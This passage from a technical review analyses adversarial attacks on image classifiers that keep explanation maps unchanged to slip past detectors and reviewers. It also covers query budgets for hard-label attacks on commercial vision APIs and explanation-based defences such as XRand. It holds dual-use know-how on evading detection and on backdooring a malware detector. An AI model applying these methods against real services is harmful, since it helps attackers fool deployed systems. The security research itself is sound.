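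The most direct successor to QuScore is AdViT (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, *Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation*, 2025), which attacks vision transformers. A transformer processes the patches of a picture in a series of blocks, and normally only the last block feeds the classification head, the layer that produces the scores. AdViT connects the same head to every block of the surrogate and averages the classification loss across them, so the noise has to disturb the early blocks too. It then adds the squared distance between the maps, as in ADV². The classification loss printed in the paper has the wrong sign, because minimising it would make the transformer more confident of the correct label.

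The experiments use two interpreters designed for transformers. One combines the attention weights of all blocks with gradients and relevance scores, and keeps only positive contributions. The other, IA-RED², scores each patch as the image passes through the network and discards patches that score below a threshold such as 0.5, so it affects the prediction as well as explaining it. An attacker who wants to keep its map unchanged must ensure that it keeps the same patches, and noise in a discarded patch cannot affect later blocks.

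AdViT's black-box attack uses the same genetic search as QuScore, again with five starting examples, a crossover rate of 0.7 and a mutation rate of 0.0001. The fitness now depends on the target's confidence and the size of the perturbation. Abdukhamidov and colleagues write that the search takes interpretability into account, but the fitness still has no term for the map. Like QuScore, AdViT therefore relies on starting examples from the surrogate to keep the map unchanged.

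AdViT reportedly achieved a 100% success rate in both the white-box and black-box settings, with confidence of up to 0.98 and 0.76 respectively. It was also used to attack models from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and DeepMind through APIs. Its surrogates are transformers, as are the main black-box targets, ViT-B and ViT-L, which are closely related to some of them. That probably makes it easier for both the wrong label and the matching explanation map to transfer, and it is unclear how well the attack would work from a convolutional surrogate.

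## Whether a matching explanation hides an attack

Matching the original explanation helps an attacker only if a changed explanation would have revealed the attack. Zhang and colleagues, who built ADV², describe the belief that an ordinary adversarial image produces an explanation map visibly different from the original's, so anyone who checks the map can catch the attack. Several detectors rely on the same belief, and some work well against attacks that ignore explanations. That doesn't mean an attack that leaves the map unchanged will go unnoticed.

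### Detectors that use explanations

In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) trained a small neural network to detect adversarial pictures from SHAP values. They computed these values for the neurons in the classifier's penultimate layer rather than for the pixels, because they expected adversarial pictures to rely more on features that predict the class well but are easily disrupted by small changes. This layer has 64 neurons in their CIFAR-10 classifier, so the detector's input is a "signature" of 640 numbers, one per neuron for each of the ten classes.

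The detector reached an AUC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. The AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial picture as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was about the same (0.965 and 0.973) on a type of attack left out of the training data.

It's less clear that the detector works because of the explanation. A single linear layer computes the class scores from the penultimate layer's activations, and in a linear model a SHAP value is a weight times the difference between an activation and its reference value. If SHAP explained the raw class scores here, the 640 numbers are the 64 activations, each shifted by a constant and multiplied by each of ten fixed weights. A detector that read the activations directly would then have the same information. The signature also differs from a pixel map, so an attack that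 keeps the map unchanged may still alter the signature.

*Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) reports even higher detection rates on ImageNet. It used SHAP values from 10,000 pairs of normal and adversarial pictures, with a fifth of them held out for testing. Two standard classifiers used these values to detect the attacks with 99.0% to 99.9% accuracy. The attacks had a budget of 0.1. If this is a limit per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, it is about three times QuScore's limit, which would make the attacks easier to detect.

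Both detectors need adversarial examples for training. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) avoids this by training an autoencoder only on the SHAP values of normal network traffic. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its training inputs, so it should reproduce unfamiliar explanations poorly.

*PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) is a detector that adds random noise to a picture and measures how much the class scores and the Integrated Gradients explanation change. It rejects the picture if either change falls outside the range seen with normal pictures. The scores and explanations changed more for adversarial pictures than for normal ones on MNIST, but less on CIFAR-10. The thresholds come from normal pictures alone, but Bhusal and colleagues chose the amount of noise by checking which level detected adversarial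 pictures best.

The detector's average AUC was 0.93 for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and 0.79 for one on ImageNet, but AUC varied widely even between similar attacks. At a budget of 8 brightness levels on the ImageNet ResNet, it was 0.97 against PGD and 0.37 against BIM. Both attacks take repeated steps along the sign of the gradient, but PGD starts from a random point and ran for 40 steps instead of BIM's 10. The detector can also miss most attacks despite a high AUC. For PGD on the CIFAR-10 ResNet at the same budget, the AUC was 0.83, but the detector caught only 12.8% of the attacks when the false-alarm rate was set to 1%.

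ML-LOO, an older detector that measures how widely an explanation's values spread, did worse in tests by Bhusal and colleagues. Its AUC was 0.90 on MNIST but 0.51 and 0.61 on two CIFAR-10 networks, which is close to guessing. This isn't a full test of ML-LOO, because they left out the version trained on adversarial examples and used Integrated Gradients instead of deleting one feature at a time.

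### An attacker who knows about the detector

All these results come from attacks that try only to change the label. Fidel and colleagues left attacks adapted to their detector for future work, noting that these are not trivial because the SHAP computation isn't differentiable. However, the linear formula at the penultimate layer is easy to differentiate. An attacker with full access could add the detector's output to the loss and lower both that output and the probability of the correct label. A black-box attacker would also need a surrogate for the detector.

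Bhusal and colleagues tested an adapted attack. It fooled the classifier every time and made the detector less accurate, even though its IoU on Integrated Gradients was only 43%. An attacker may therefore not need a closely matching explanation to weaken this kind of detector. Bhusal and colleagues still describe the detector as competitive.

A detector can also catch an attack even when the map matches. Zhang and colleagues tested ADV² against feature squeezing, which filters a picture and checks whether the prediction changes, without using explanations. With a smoothing filter, it caught 97.3% of ordinary PGD pictures and 98.6% to 99.0% of ADV² pictures, so matching the map gave the attacker no protection.

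They then added a loss term that keeps the prediction the same before and after smoothing. Detection fell to 16.5% for examples tuned to the interpreter MASK and 3.4% for those tuned to RTS, a network trained to predict which parts of a picture the classifier needs. The maps matched about as well as before. A different smoothing filter still caught 51.7% of the adapted MASK examples and 29.4% of the adapted RTS examples.

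### How similar are two maps?

The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which compares only marked and unmarked pixels. An attribution map contains a range of values, so IoU needs a threshold to separate the two. The table gives the values of a hypothetical nine-cell map before and after an attack.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1.0 → 0.5 | 0.7 → 1.0 | 0.2 → 0.4 |
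| Centre | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0.4 → 0.7 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| Bottom | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

At a threshold of 0.3, the original map marks four cells. The new map marks the same four plus the top right one, so the IoU is 4/5, or 0.8. At a threshold of 0.7, each map marks two cells, but they have only the top middle one in common, so the IoU is 1/3.

Zhang and colleagues call a map plausible if its IoU with the original exceeds 0.5. They took this cutoff from object detection, where a predicted region's IoU must exceed it to count as a detection. The new map meets this cutoff at only one of the two thresholds.

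Abdukhamidov and colleagues average the IoU over nine thresholds, presumably 0.1 to 0.9. In the example, the nine scores are 1, 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.75, 0.5, 0.33, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.58. The new map passes again, although its brightest cell has moved and the two maps do not overlap at the top two thresholds.

Averaging over thresholds avoids choosing a single convenient one, but low thresholds can raise the score without showing much agreement. At a threshold of 0.1, both maps mark eight of the nine cells. Any two maps that do so share at least seven cells, so their IoU is at least 0.78 even if their brightest areas are in opposite corners.

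Coarse maps cause a different problem. Each of the 49 cells in a ResNet-50 CAM map covers 32 × 32 pixels of the picture. If a marked block four cells wide and three cells high moves sideways by one cell, the IoU drops to 9/15, or 0.6 (ignoring the smoothing from enlarging the map). Changes within a cell don't affect the score. An input-gradient map can have the opposite problem. If it marks scattered single pixels and they all move by one pixel, the IoU drops to zero, though the two maps would look the same to a person.

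### QuScore's IoU scores

Abdukhamidov and colleagues report these results for QuScore, the black-box attack that matches the map only on a surrogate:

- With the input gradient, the median IoU was above 0.9 on all three datasets.
- With CAM, it was also above 0.9 when the target was ResNet-50 or DenseNet-169.
- CAM scores varied more for VGG-19 and Inception-V3, though they put the medians above 0.8 overall.

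CAM on Inception-V3 was also unstable on ImageNet when the operator filtered the pictures by random resizing or bit-depth reduction. These weaker results make sense because CAM depends on the last convolutional layer, and the surrogates were ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, so a match made on one of them may not carry over to a network with a different design. Standard VGG-19 also lacks the averaging layer that CAM needs, so the experiments must have used an adapted version of either the network or the method.

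The input-gradient scores are harder to explain, because QuScore seems to do better than ADV² despite having less access to the target. Zhang and colleagues found that ADV², even with full access, got its lowest IoU scores with this interpreter. They argue that it is difficult to change the label while leaving the gradient intact because the attack itself follows the gradient.

Differences in thresholds or attack type may explain some of this. Counting unmarked pixels as agreement would also produce very high scores for sparse maps. Two unrelated maps that each mark 5% of the picture agree on about 90% of the pixels, but their IoU is only about 0.03. This second explanation is only a guess, because Abdukhamidov and colleagues describe the ordinary IoU.

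A median can also hide failures. Many pictures never needed the genetic search, so if crossover makes the explanations match less closely, the affected scores would be in the lower half. Separate results for the pictures that needed the search would show whether this happens.

### Would the map have changed anyway?

A high IoU is impressive only if an attack that ignores the map scores much lower. Zhang and colleagues compared ADV² with ordinary PGD, which ignores the map. On ResNet-50, PGD had an IoU of 0.21 with MASK and 0.29 with RTS, while ADV² had 0.65 and 0.93. The researchers also measured the average difference between corresponding values in the two maps. With CAM, this fell from 0.22 for PGD to 0.05 for ADV². With the input gradient, it fell only from 0.10 to 0.04, because PGD had not changed that map much.

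This is good evidence that ADV² preserves the map, but the PGD scores can't serve as a baseline for QuScore. Zhang and colleagues chose the wrong label at random and pushed the classifier's confidence in it close to 1. If the classifier confidently labels a picture of a cat "bus", the map may well be very different from the original. But QuScore accepts any wrong label, often with a confidence below 0.5. That label may be "lynx", and the map for "lynx" would probably highlight the same part of the picture as the map for "cat".

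A fairer control would run the same genetic search from starting examples made without the map term. If the resulting examples also had a median IoU of 0.8, matching the map on the surrogate would have achieved nothing. An even simpler control, which needs no attack, would calculate the IoU between two maps of the unaltered cat picture, one for "tiger cat" and one for the runner-up, "lynx". Abdukhamidov and colleagues report neither comparison.

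### Which label does the map explain?

A classifier has a separate score for every class, so an interpreter can draw a map for any class. A service that explains its decisions would normally explain the label it predicts. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, MASK does this by looking for the parts of the picture that support the current prediction. After an attack changes the prediction from "cat" to "bus", the service explains "bus", and ADV² makes that explanation look like the earlier one for "cat".

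The choice of label affects how hard it is to match the explanation. Zhang and colleagues show that, with Integrated Gradients, a large change in a prediction requires a large change in its map, because the map's values add up to the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's. If an attack raises the probability of "bus" from 0.05 to 0.90, the values in the "bus" map must change by a total of at least 0.85.

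This is a weak obstacle, as they acknowledge. A total of 0.85 spread over 150,528 values averages less than 0.00001 per value. The argument also assumes that both maps explain the same label. If the service first explains a 0.90 probability of "cat" and later a 0.90 probability of "bus", and both probabilities are near zero at the baseline, the two maps have the same total and could be identical.

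When the map is made from the input gradient, it may hardly depend on which of the two labels it explains. Suppose "cat" and "lynx" are the only classes with any probability. Their probabilities add up to 1, so any change that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Their gradients are therefore exact opposites, and because the map shows absolute values, the two maps are the same. Real classifiers also give other classes some probability, but the maps could still be very similar near the boundary between two labels.

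It's unclear which label QuScore's maps explain, because Abdukhamidov and colleagues use the same letter for the original class and for the class in the input-gradient formula. If they drew both maps for the original class, their IoU scores rely on a map that an operator could not produce, because the operator doesn't know that class.

Even a perfectly matched map can look wrong. Suppose an attack changes the label on a photograph of a dog to "bus", and the map still marks the dog. The map makes the mistake easier to notice, though the reviewer would probably notice it anyway. If the attack instead changes the label to a similar breed of dog, a map that marks the dog looks right. But it would probably look just as right if the attacker had not tried to match the map, as long as it stayed somewhere on the dog.

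Matching the map therefore helps an attacker most when the reviewer can't judge the label and an ordinary attack would move the map somewhere implausible. Skin lesions may be such a case. Zhang and colleagues report IoU scores above 0.62 for ADV² on lesion photographs with all four interpreters, but they didn't ask dermatologists to look at the results.

### Has anyone tried to spot the attack?

Abdukhamidov and colleagues claim that their maps are difficult to detect "even by human analysts", citing the IoU scores and some example pictures. Zhang and colleagues likewise call their maps perceptually indistinguishable from the originals, citing examples and similarity scores. Neither group had independent reviewers judge the maps.

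Comparing the new map with the original is also the wrong way to test what a reviewer would notice. The attacker submits only the altered picture, so the reviewer never sees the original map and has to judge whether the new one makes sense by itself. A map that moved from the dog's face to its body could have a low IoU and still look reasonable, while one with a high IoU could look strange beside the new label.

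A proper study would show reviewers a mix of normal pictures, ordinary attacks and attacks with matched maps, each with its predicted label. Only some reviewers would see the explanations. Matching would count as removing a safeguard only if the explanations helped reviewers catch ordinary attacks but not matched ones. The study would also need to include the classifier's ordinary mistakes, because their maps may look as odd as those of attacks.

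A trained detector could detect differences that people miss. Abdukhamidov and colleagues say that the input-gradient maps of their adversarial pictures contain less noise than the original maps, and conclude that the adversarial maps seem more reliable. A detector could learn to flag this unusual lack of noise. ML-LOO already measures the spread of an explanation's values, which an attack can change while leaving the brightest region in place. The QuScore and ADV² experiments don't include a detector trained on explanations, so it's unknown whether one would flag their maps.

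### Comparing several interpreters

An operator could also compute several explanations of the same prediction. CAM, MASK and the input gradient each capture a different aspect of the classifier, so an attacker who matches one of these maps might still disturb the others.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50. The table shows the average difference between the original and adversarial maps, so lower numbers mean a closer match. Each column is an attack, and each row is the interpreter used to check it.

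| Checked with | Tuned to input gradient | Tuned to CAM | Tuned to MASK | Tuned to RTS | Ordinary PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

They conclude that an attack tuned to one interpreter does about as badly on the others as ordinary PGD. That is true for most pairs, but attacks tuned to CAM reduced the difference by 36% with MASK and 41% with RTS, compared with PGD. Tuning to MASK instead raised the difference with RTS to 0.74, which is so far above the other values that it may be a misprint.

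The operator can't use these differences directly, because each is again a difference from the original picture's map. The operator can instead compare the CAM and MASK maps of the same submitted picture, but these often disagree on normal pictures too. Zhang and colleagues name this as one of the main problems with this defence.

For example, suppose the IoU between the two interpreters' maps is normally distributed, with a mean of 0.40 on normal pictures and 0.30 on attacked ones, and a standard deviation of 0.15 for both. To keep false alarms at 5%, the operator would have to flag only pictures with an IoU below about 0.15, which would catch about 16% of the attacks. The comparison is useful only if attacks increase the disagreement by much more than it varies between normal pictures.

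A detector could instead learn which combinations of explanations are normal. According to Bhusal and colleagues, two earlier detectors, X-ensemble and ExAD, combine several explanation methods in this way, but both need adversarial examples for training. An attack that matches several explanation maps at once might look very different from those examples.

Such an attack is easy to write down. The attacker extends the joint loss of ADV² with one map term for each interpreter:

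−log p(x′) + λ₁‖g₁(x′) − m₁‖² + λ₂‖g₂(x′) − m₂‖² + …

Here g₁ and g₂ are the interpreters, and m₁ and m₂ are their maps of the original picture. Every extra term restricts the attacker further, and an interpreter that has to search for its map, such as MASK, also slows each step. Zhang and colleagues expected attackers to try this, but they left both the combined defence and the attack on it for later work, so their experiments give no success rate. A QuScore attacker would also have to match all of the operator's interpreters on the surrogate and would need every match to carry over to the target.

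## What an explanation costs in queries and what it saves

An explanation can reduce the number of queries an attack needs, but obtaining it may take queries too. Its value also depends on how many queries the attack would need without it. Recent attacks that use only the model's predicted labels can fool a standard ImageNet classifier with a median of a few dozen queries, so an explanation can now save far fewer queries than it could before.

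### Counting the queries

A full query count includes the predictions the attacker requests during the attack and any queries used to obtain explanations. It also includes queries used in preparation, such as tuning the attack or training a surrogate on the target's outputs, and queries used on images on which the attack fails.

QuScore's results have a median of five queries and means in the hundreds, so they must come from a lopsided distribution. For example, suppose an attack succeeds on ten pictures after 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 120, 350, 900 and 2,600 queries. The total is 4,000, so the mean is 400, but the median is 5. The median describes a typical picture, while the mean shows how many queries the attack needs over a whole set of pictures.

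Suppose the attack also fails on an eleventh picture, stopping after 10,000 queries. A paper that averages only over successes would still report a mean of 400, but the attacker has used 14,000 queries for ten successes, or 1,400 each. With a limit of 1,000 queries per picture, the attack would also fail on the picture that took 2,600, but it would use only about 378 queries per success. A mean is therefore hard to interpret without the query limit and the success rate.

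In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran several hard-label attacks on ResNet-50, including the attack from *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), a version of Bounce, and their own DPAttack. Any wrong label counted as success, and no pixel value could change by more than 0.05, or about 13 of the 256 brightness levels. The limit in this table is 1,000 queries, and the last column is a recalculation that counts every failure as 1,000 queries.

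| Attack | Success rate | Median queries | Mean queries | Queries per success, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounce | 22.0% | 8 | 184 | 3,729 |
| ADBA | 93.5% | 97 | 163 | 233 |
| DPAttack | 97.5% | 36 | 131 | 157 |

Bounce has by far the lowest median query count, but it uses more than 20 times as many queries per success as DPAttack because it usually fails if it doesn't succeed almost immediately.

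### Where the explanation comes from

If the service returns explanations, one costs a single query, often the same query that returns the prediction.

An explanation from a surrogate requires no queries to the target, but the attacker needs a suitable model, preferably one with an architecture similar to the target's. An attacker with such a model could also try a plain transfer-based attack, so the explanation is useful only if it improves on that attack.

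The third option is to compute the explanation by querying the target, usually with LIME or Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works from queries. Each sample is a copy of the input with random parts hidden, and the number of samples depends on the tool's settings:

- The documentation for SHAP gives a default of 2M + 2,048 samples for M features. Seldon's *KernelSHAP* documentation gives the same formula.
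- For images, the R version of LIME by Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty, in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, defaults to 50 segments and 1,000 samples. For tables and text it defaults to 5,000.
- DIANNA, a toolkit for explaining models, uses 5,000 samples for LIME on images.
- Xplique, a library from deel-ai, uses only 150.

A sample can also take more than one query. Kernel SHAP fills the hidden parts with values from a set of background inputs and averages the model's outputs. Each sample takes one query per background input, so one for a single plain grey image and ten for a set of ten photographs.

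### A budget for one photograph

This example assumes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a service that returns scores, and a single background image for Kernel SHAP. The prices below use the $0.25 per query that Quan and colleagues assumed for their extraction attacks.

| What the attacker buys | Queries | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation returned by the service | 1 | $0.25 |
| LIME, 150 samples | 150 | $37.50 |
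| LIME, 1,000 samples | 1,000 | $250 |
| Kernel SHAP, 50 segments | 2,148 | $537 |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 5,000 | $1,250 |
| Kernel SHAP, every pixel | 102,400 | $25,600 |
| A complete DPAttack, per success | 157 | $39 |

In every row except the last, the attacker still has an unaltered photograph. DPAttack fools ResNet-50 on 97.5% of photographs within the 1,000 queries that LIME uses for its samples. Even if LIME's explanation let the attacker succeed with one more query, it would have taken more queries than it saved.

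Running Kernel SHAP on every pixel is impractical, and DIANNA's tutorial recommends dividing the image into segments first. But with 50 segments, each one covers about 1,000 pixels, or 3,000 colour values, which all share one score. SHAP's current default also keeps only the ten most important features, so the attacker makes 2,148 queries and gets scores for only ten segments.

Hiding part of an image also changes it differently from adding faint noise. Earlier work used Shapley values to find which frequencies in an image a classifier is sensitive to. Liu and colleagues rejected this measure because it comes from removing frequencies, while an attacker adds noise to them.

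LIME and Kernel SHAP also work best with scores, since hiding a few segments may seldom change the label.

### Making a computed explanation cheaper

An attacker could hide each of the 50 segments once and record the drop in score, as TextFooler does with words. That takes 51 queries, including one for the original photograph. But DPAttack fools ResNet-50 on 55% of photographs within 50 queries, so even this crude explanation takes about as many queries as a complete attack on an easy photograph.

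Ten segments can be shown or hidden in only 1,024 combinations, and a few dozen samples might be enough to rank the segments roughly. But each segment would cover a tenth of the photograph, and the attacker may learn little more from such a coarse map than where the object is, which is usually obvious from the picture.

Reusing an explanation across inputs is more promising. If one explanation takes 1,000 queries and is used for 100 inputs, it adds ten queries to each attack. This could work for pictures from a fixed camera, where the same object stays in the same place, or for reviews that share the words that indicate their class. It is less likely to work for unrelated photographs, because LIME divides each picture into segments based on its contents.

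### Attacks that manage without one

Attacks that don't use explanations have quickly come to need fewer queries. Square Attack, from 2020, changes square patches at random positions and keeps a change if it moves the target's scores toward the attacker's goal. On ImageNet, under an L∞ budget and with any wrong label counting as success, it needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier attack. It is still a common baseline, but it works only when the target returns scores.

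RayS, also from 2020, needs only labels. It changes every pixel value by the same amount r, so it only has to choose a sign for each one. It starts with all plus signs, reverses the signs in one block of the picture at a time, and keeps a reversal if it lets a smaller r change the label. The blocks get smaller as the search goes on. RayS finds the smallest r by bisection, which takes about ten queries for an accuracy of 0.001.

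Wang and colleagues noticed that an attacker can tell which of two sign patterns is better without knowing r this accurately. ADBA tests both patterns at the same strength. Suppose the first changes the label at strengths of 0.32 or more, and the second at 0.25 or more. At 0.4 both succeed, at 0.2 both fail, and at 0.3 only the second succeeds. ADBA therefore picks the second after six queries, while two bisections would have taken about 20.

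A refined version, ADBA-md, chooses each r so that a pattern has an even chance of changing the label. If the two patterns behave independently, a test then separates them half the time, so separating them takes two tests, or four queries, on average. In practice it took 3.4 to 3.9 queries. On six ImageNet classifiers, with a limit of 10,000 queries and the same L∞ budget of 0.05, ADBA-md succeeded on 99.5% to 100% of pictures. Its mean number of queries ranged from 198 to 686, and its median from 115 to 273.

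DPAttack, from January 2026, adds a better starting pattern. It divides the photograph into small blocks and measures how much each frequency varies between blocks. It then generates random noise with the same variation and keeps only the signs. These steps require no queries. On ResNet-50, this pattern changes the label at an average strength of 0.078, compared with 0.354 for ADBA's starting pattern, so it is often close to the budget of 0.05 before the search begins. The search then reverses whole runs of equal signs instead of blocks of a fixed size, so it has roughly 6,000 to 20,000 units to consider instead of 150,528.

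The theory behind the starting pattern is less convincing than the result. Liu and colleagues argue that classifiers are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in ordinary photographs. For a vision transformer, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was between 0.81 and 0.93 in all three image channels. For ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 in the two colour channels but only 0.03 in the brightness channel, which they describe as the most sensitive. The pattern still works well on ResNet-50, perhaps because coarse, blocky noise disrupts classifiers in general.

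The next table shows how both attacks did on ResNet-50 as the query limit rose. The means and medians cover only successful attacks.

| Query limit | ADBA: success | ADBA: mean, median | DPAttack: success | DPAttack: mean, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.5% | 32, 31 | 55.0% | 23, 20 |
| 100 | 49.5% | 56, 59 | 66.0% | 31, 20 |
| 500 | 87.5% | 128, 88 | 92.0% | 97, 29 |
| 1,000 | 93.5% | 163, 97 | 97.5% | 131, 36 |
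| 3,000 | 99.0% | 236, 100 | 100% | 180, 39 |

DPAttack starts the search in a good direction without querying for an explanation, which is the benefit attackers hoped to get from one. A returned explanation could still give a better direction. Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that the correct gradient signs for the 20% to 30% of pixel values with the largest gradients are enough for a success rate above 70%. An attacker who receives a signed gradient gets all of those signs from one query.

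### When would paying for an explanation make sense?

An explanation reduces the total number of queries in an attack only if it saves more queries than it takes to produce. If producing it takes 1,000 queries and using it halves the number needed for the attack itself, the total falls only if the attack would have taken more than 2,000 queries without it.

Some older attacks took far more queries than that, and an explanation can save more queries when the underlying attack is less efficient. On ResNet-50, Xiang and colleagues' mask saved about 16,600 queries with gradient estimation but only 47 with random search. With gradient estimation, the mask would have saved far more queries than it used even if producing it had taken as many as LIME needs.

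Explanations can save more queries on difficult targets. Liu and colleagues attacked a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on photographs of objects in unusual settings. DPAttack succeeded on 78.5% of the photographs with a limit of 1,000 queries, using a mean of 186, and on 98.0% with a limit of 15,000, using a mean of 1,022. The additional successes must have averaged about 4,400 queries each.

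An attacker could therefore start without an explanation and generate one only for pictures on which the attack fails. After 1,000 failed queries, the attack would need about 3,400 more on such a picture. An explanation that took 1,000 queries and halved the remainder would save about 700. It is unknown whether a LIME map would halve the remainder, and a map that helps with easy pictures may not help with these.

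DPAttack succeeded on only about half the pictures within 1,000 queries against an adversarially trained ImageNet network, and on little more than a fifth against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

### Comparisons with older attacks

Most explanation-guided attacks have not faced a recent competitor. The table lists the main comparisons in some of the papers on images.

| Explanation-guided attack | Compared with |
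|---|---|
| Jing, Meng and colleagues, 2019 | Boundary Attack, 2017 |
| Xiang and colleagues, 2021 | The same searches without a mask, and an attack with a segmentation mask |
| Quan and colleagues, 2022 | Random probes, a version of the 2019 method of Cheng and colleagues, and QEBA, 2020 |
| XSub, 2024 | EG-Booster, 2021, which also uses explanations |
| MEAttack, 2024 | AutoZOOM, 2019 |
| BlackCAtt, 2025 | Square Attack, 2020 |

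The age of the baseline attack matters a great deal. In the ResNet-50 tests by Liu and colleagues, HopSkipJump succeeded on 20.5% of images within 1,000 queries, while RayS succeeded on 89.5%. Even if EG-Booster doubled HopSkipJump's rate here, as it did on CIFAR-10, the rate would be 41%, less than half of what RayS achieves without an explanation.

The explanations may still have been useful. Comparing an attack with and without its explanation, as Xiang and colleagues did for their mask, is the right way to find out what the explanation contributes to that attack. But to show that an attacker should choose that attack over others, someone would also have to compare it with ADBA or DPAttack on the same pictures, with the same target and perturbation budget, and count every query.

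### Why figures from different papers can't be ranked

Quan and colleagues' EGTA reached 61.0% after 1,000 queries using only labels and the target's gradient, and DPAttack reached 97.5% without any explanation. EGTA had to produce one particular wrong label, while DPAttack could produce any wrong label, so the higher figure doesn't show that DPAttack is better.

Their perturbation budgets also differ. A change of 0.05 to every value in a photograph has an L2 length of about 19.4, which is more than EGTA's limit of 12.5 in that test and over 15 times its limit of 1.25 in the score-based one. But EGTA's L2 budget allowed larger changes to single pixels.

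QuScore averaged 189 queries on ResNet-50, close to DPAttack's 180 at the 3,000-query limit, but the two attacks ran under different conditions. QuScore had a surrogate and the target's scores, which made its task easier. However, it could change each pixel by only 8 brightness levels, compared with about 13 for DPAttack, and it tried to keep the attribution map unchanged, both of which made its task harder.

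Query counts for the same attack can differ widely between experiments. Wang and colleagues report a mean of 794 queries and a median of 332 for ADBA on ResNet-50. Liu and colleagues report a mean of 249 and a median of 102 for the same attack, architecture and perturbation budget. The first experiment allowed up to 10,000 queries and the second up to 5,000, but ADBA succeeded at least 99% of the time in both, so the limit can't explain the gap between the medians. RayS shows a similar gap, with medians of 721 and 263. The second experiment probably used easier images or a ResNet-50 with different weights.

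Small differences within one paper can also be due to chance. Liu and colleagues used 200 pictures per test, so one picture changes the success rate by half a percentage point. Bounce succeeded on 25.5% of pictures with a limit of 500 queries but on only 22.0% with a limit of 1,000. Extra queries can't make an attack fail, so the two figures must come from separate runs or different pictures.

### What commercial services give away

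Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services, using only the top label. With the same L∞ budget of 0.05, DPAttack succeeded on 100% of pictures on Imagga and Google Cloud Vision, 90% on Baidu and 75% on Tencent. It averaged about 20 queries on each service. ADBA succeeded on between 33% and 83% of pictures. A labelling service can describe one object in several correct ways, so some of these successes may have changed the label without making it badly wrong. Still, the results suggest that an attacker who wants any wrong label from such a service doesn't need an explanation.

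EGTA and XSub require a service whose operator has chosen to return explanations, which don't come automatically with predictions. In the software Seldon documents, for example, an explanation requires a separate call, and the caller can set the number of samples. An operator can therefore offer predictions to everyone while withholding explanations or limiting them to selected customers.

The operator also has to compute the explanation. Kernel SHAP with 50 segments runs the model 2,148 times, even though the attacker counts the explanation as one query. If the operator charged for all of those runs, the explanation would cost the attacker as much as computing it through queries. The input gradient helps an attacker most and takes the least computation, only one backward pass, so an operator could return it with every prediction with little extra work.

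## Defences and what they cost the honest user

An operator can make explanations less useful to an attacker, check queries for signs of an attack, or train a model that is harder to fool. Each defence makes the service worse in some way for honest users.

### Giving away less of the explanation

The simplest defence is to return no explanation, but then honest users don't get one either. This stops EGTA and XSub, but not attacks that explain a surrogate or derive an explanation from the target's scores. Oksuz and colleagues report the same problem with model extraction, where attackers who derived their own explanations kept part of the advantage that explanations gave them.

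Dropping the signs from explanations works better for photographs than for tables. In Quan and colleagues' score-based tests with the raw gradient, it cut the attacker's success rate after 1,000 queries from 76.7% to 10.0%. People lose little, because heatmaps usually hide the signs anyway. If a bank drops the signs when explaining a loan decision based on ten features, however, an attacker who gets scores can recover all ten in eleven queries by changing each feature slightly, while an honest applicant no longer learns whether her income helped or hurt.

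An operator could also show only the ten most important features, probably as many as most people would read. But an attack that changes few features needs no more than that, and XSub can work with the single most important pixel. If the operator lowers the explanation's resolution, an attacker still has a region to search. The attacker can also train a surrogate on the coarser explanations, which is how EGSMA benefited from Grad-CAM's coarse maps.

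Adding fresh noise to every explanation can hurt honest users more than attackers. Suppose a feature's true value is 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Someone who asks once learns almost nothing, but an attacker who asks 100 times and averages the answers reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.1. Reusing the same noise for a repeated input doesn't solve this, because the attacker can submit slightly different inputs, which have nearly the same explanation but get new noise.

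Oksuz and colleagues report that in one test, small changes to the explanations altered the accuracy of extracted copies by only 0.49 to 0.65 percentage points. Another defence, which combined clipping, masking and noise, did much better against attacks that try to determine whether a record was in the training data. It reduced the leakage of this information by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%. Neither result is strong evidence about adversarial examples, which require different information from the explanation.

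### XRand: shuffling the top features once

*XRand* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2022) avoids the averaging problem by drawing the noise once and reusing it. It is designed for a malware detector that returns SHAP values and trains partly on files submitted by users. An attacker can add up the SHAP values from many queries to such a detector to find the features that most strongly suggest a harmless file. The attacker then plants those features in training files as a backdoor, so that malware containing them later passes as harmless.

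XRand works in three steps:

1. The operator adds up each feature's SHAP values over the training data and ranks the features by their totals.
2. Each of the top k features either keeps its place or swaps with one of the next τ features. It keeps its place with probability e^β/(e^β + τ − 1). Swaps that do less damage to the accuracy of the explanations are more likely.
3. When a user submits a file, the operator computes its SHAP explanation and adjusts the values to fit the new order, while keeping the explanation as close as possible to the model's behaviour near that file.

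For example, if the ranking begins A, B, C, D and XRand swaps A with C, every returned explanation must rank them C, B, A, D in importance, with ties allowed.

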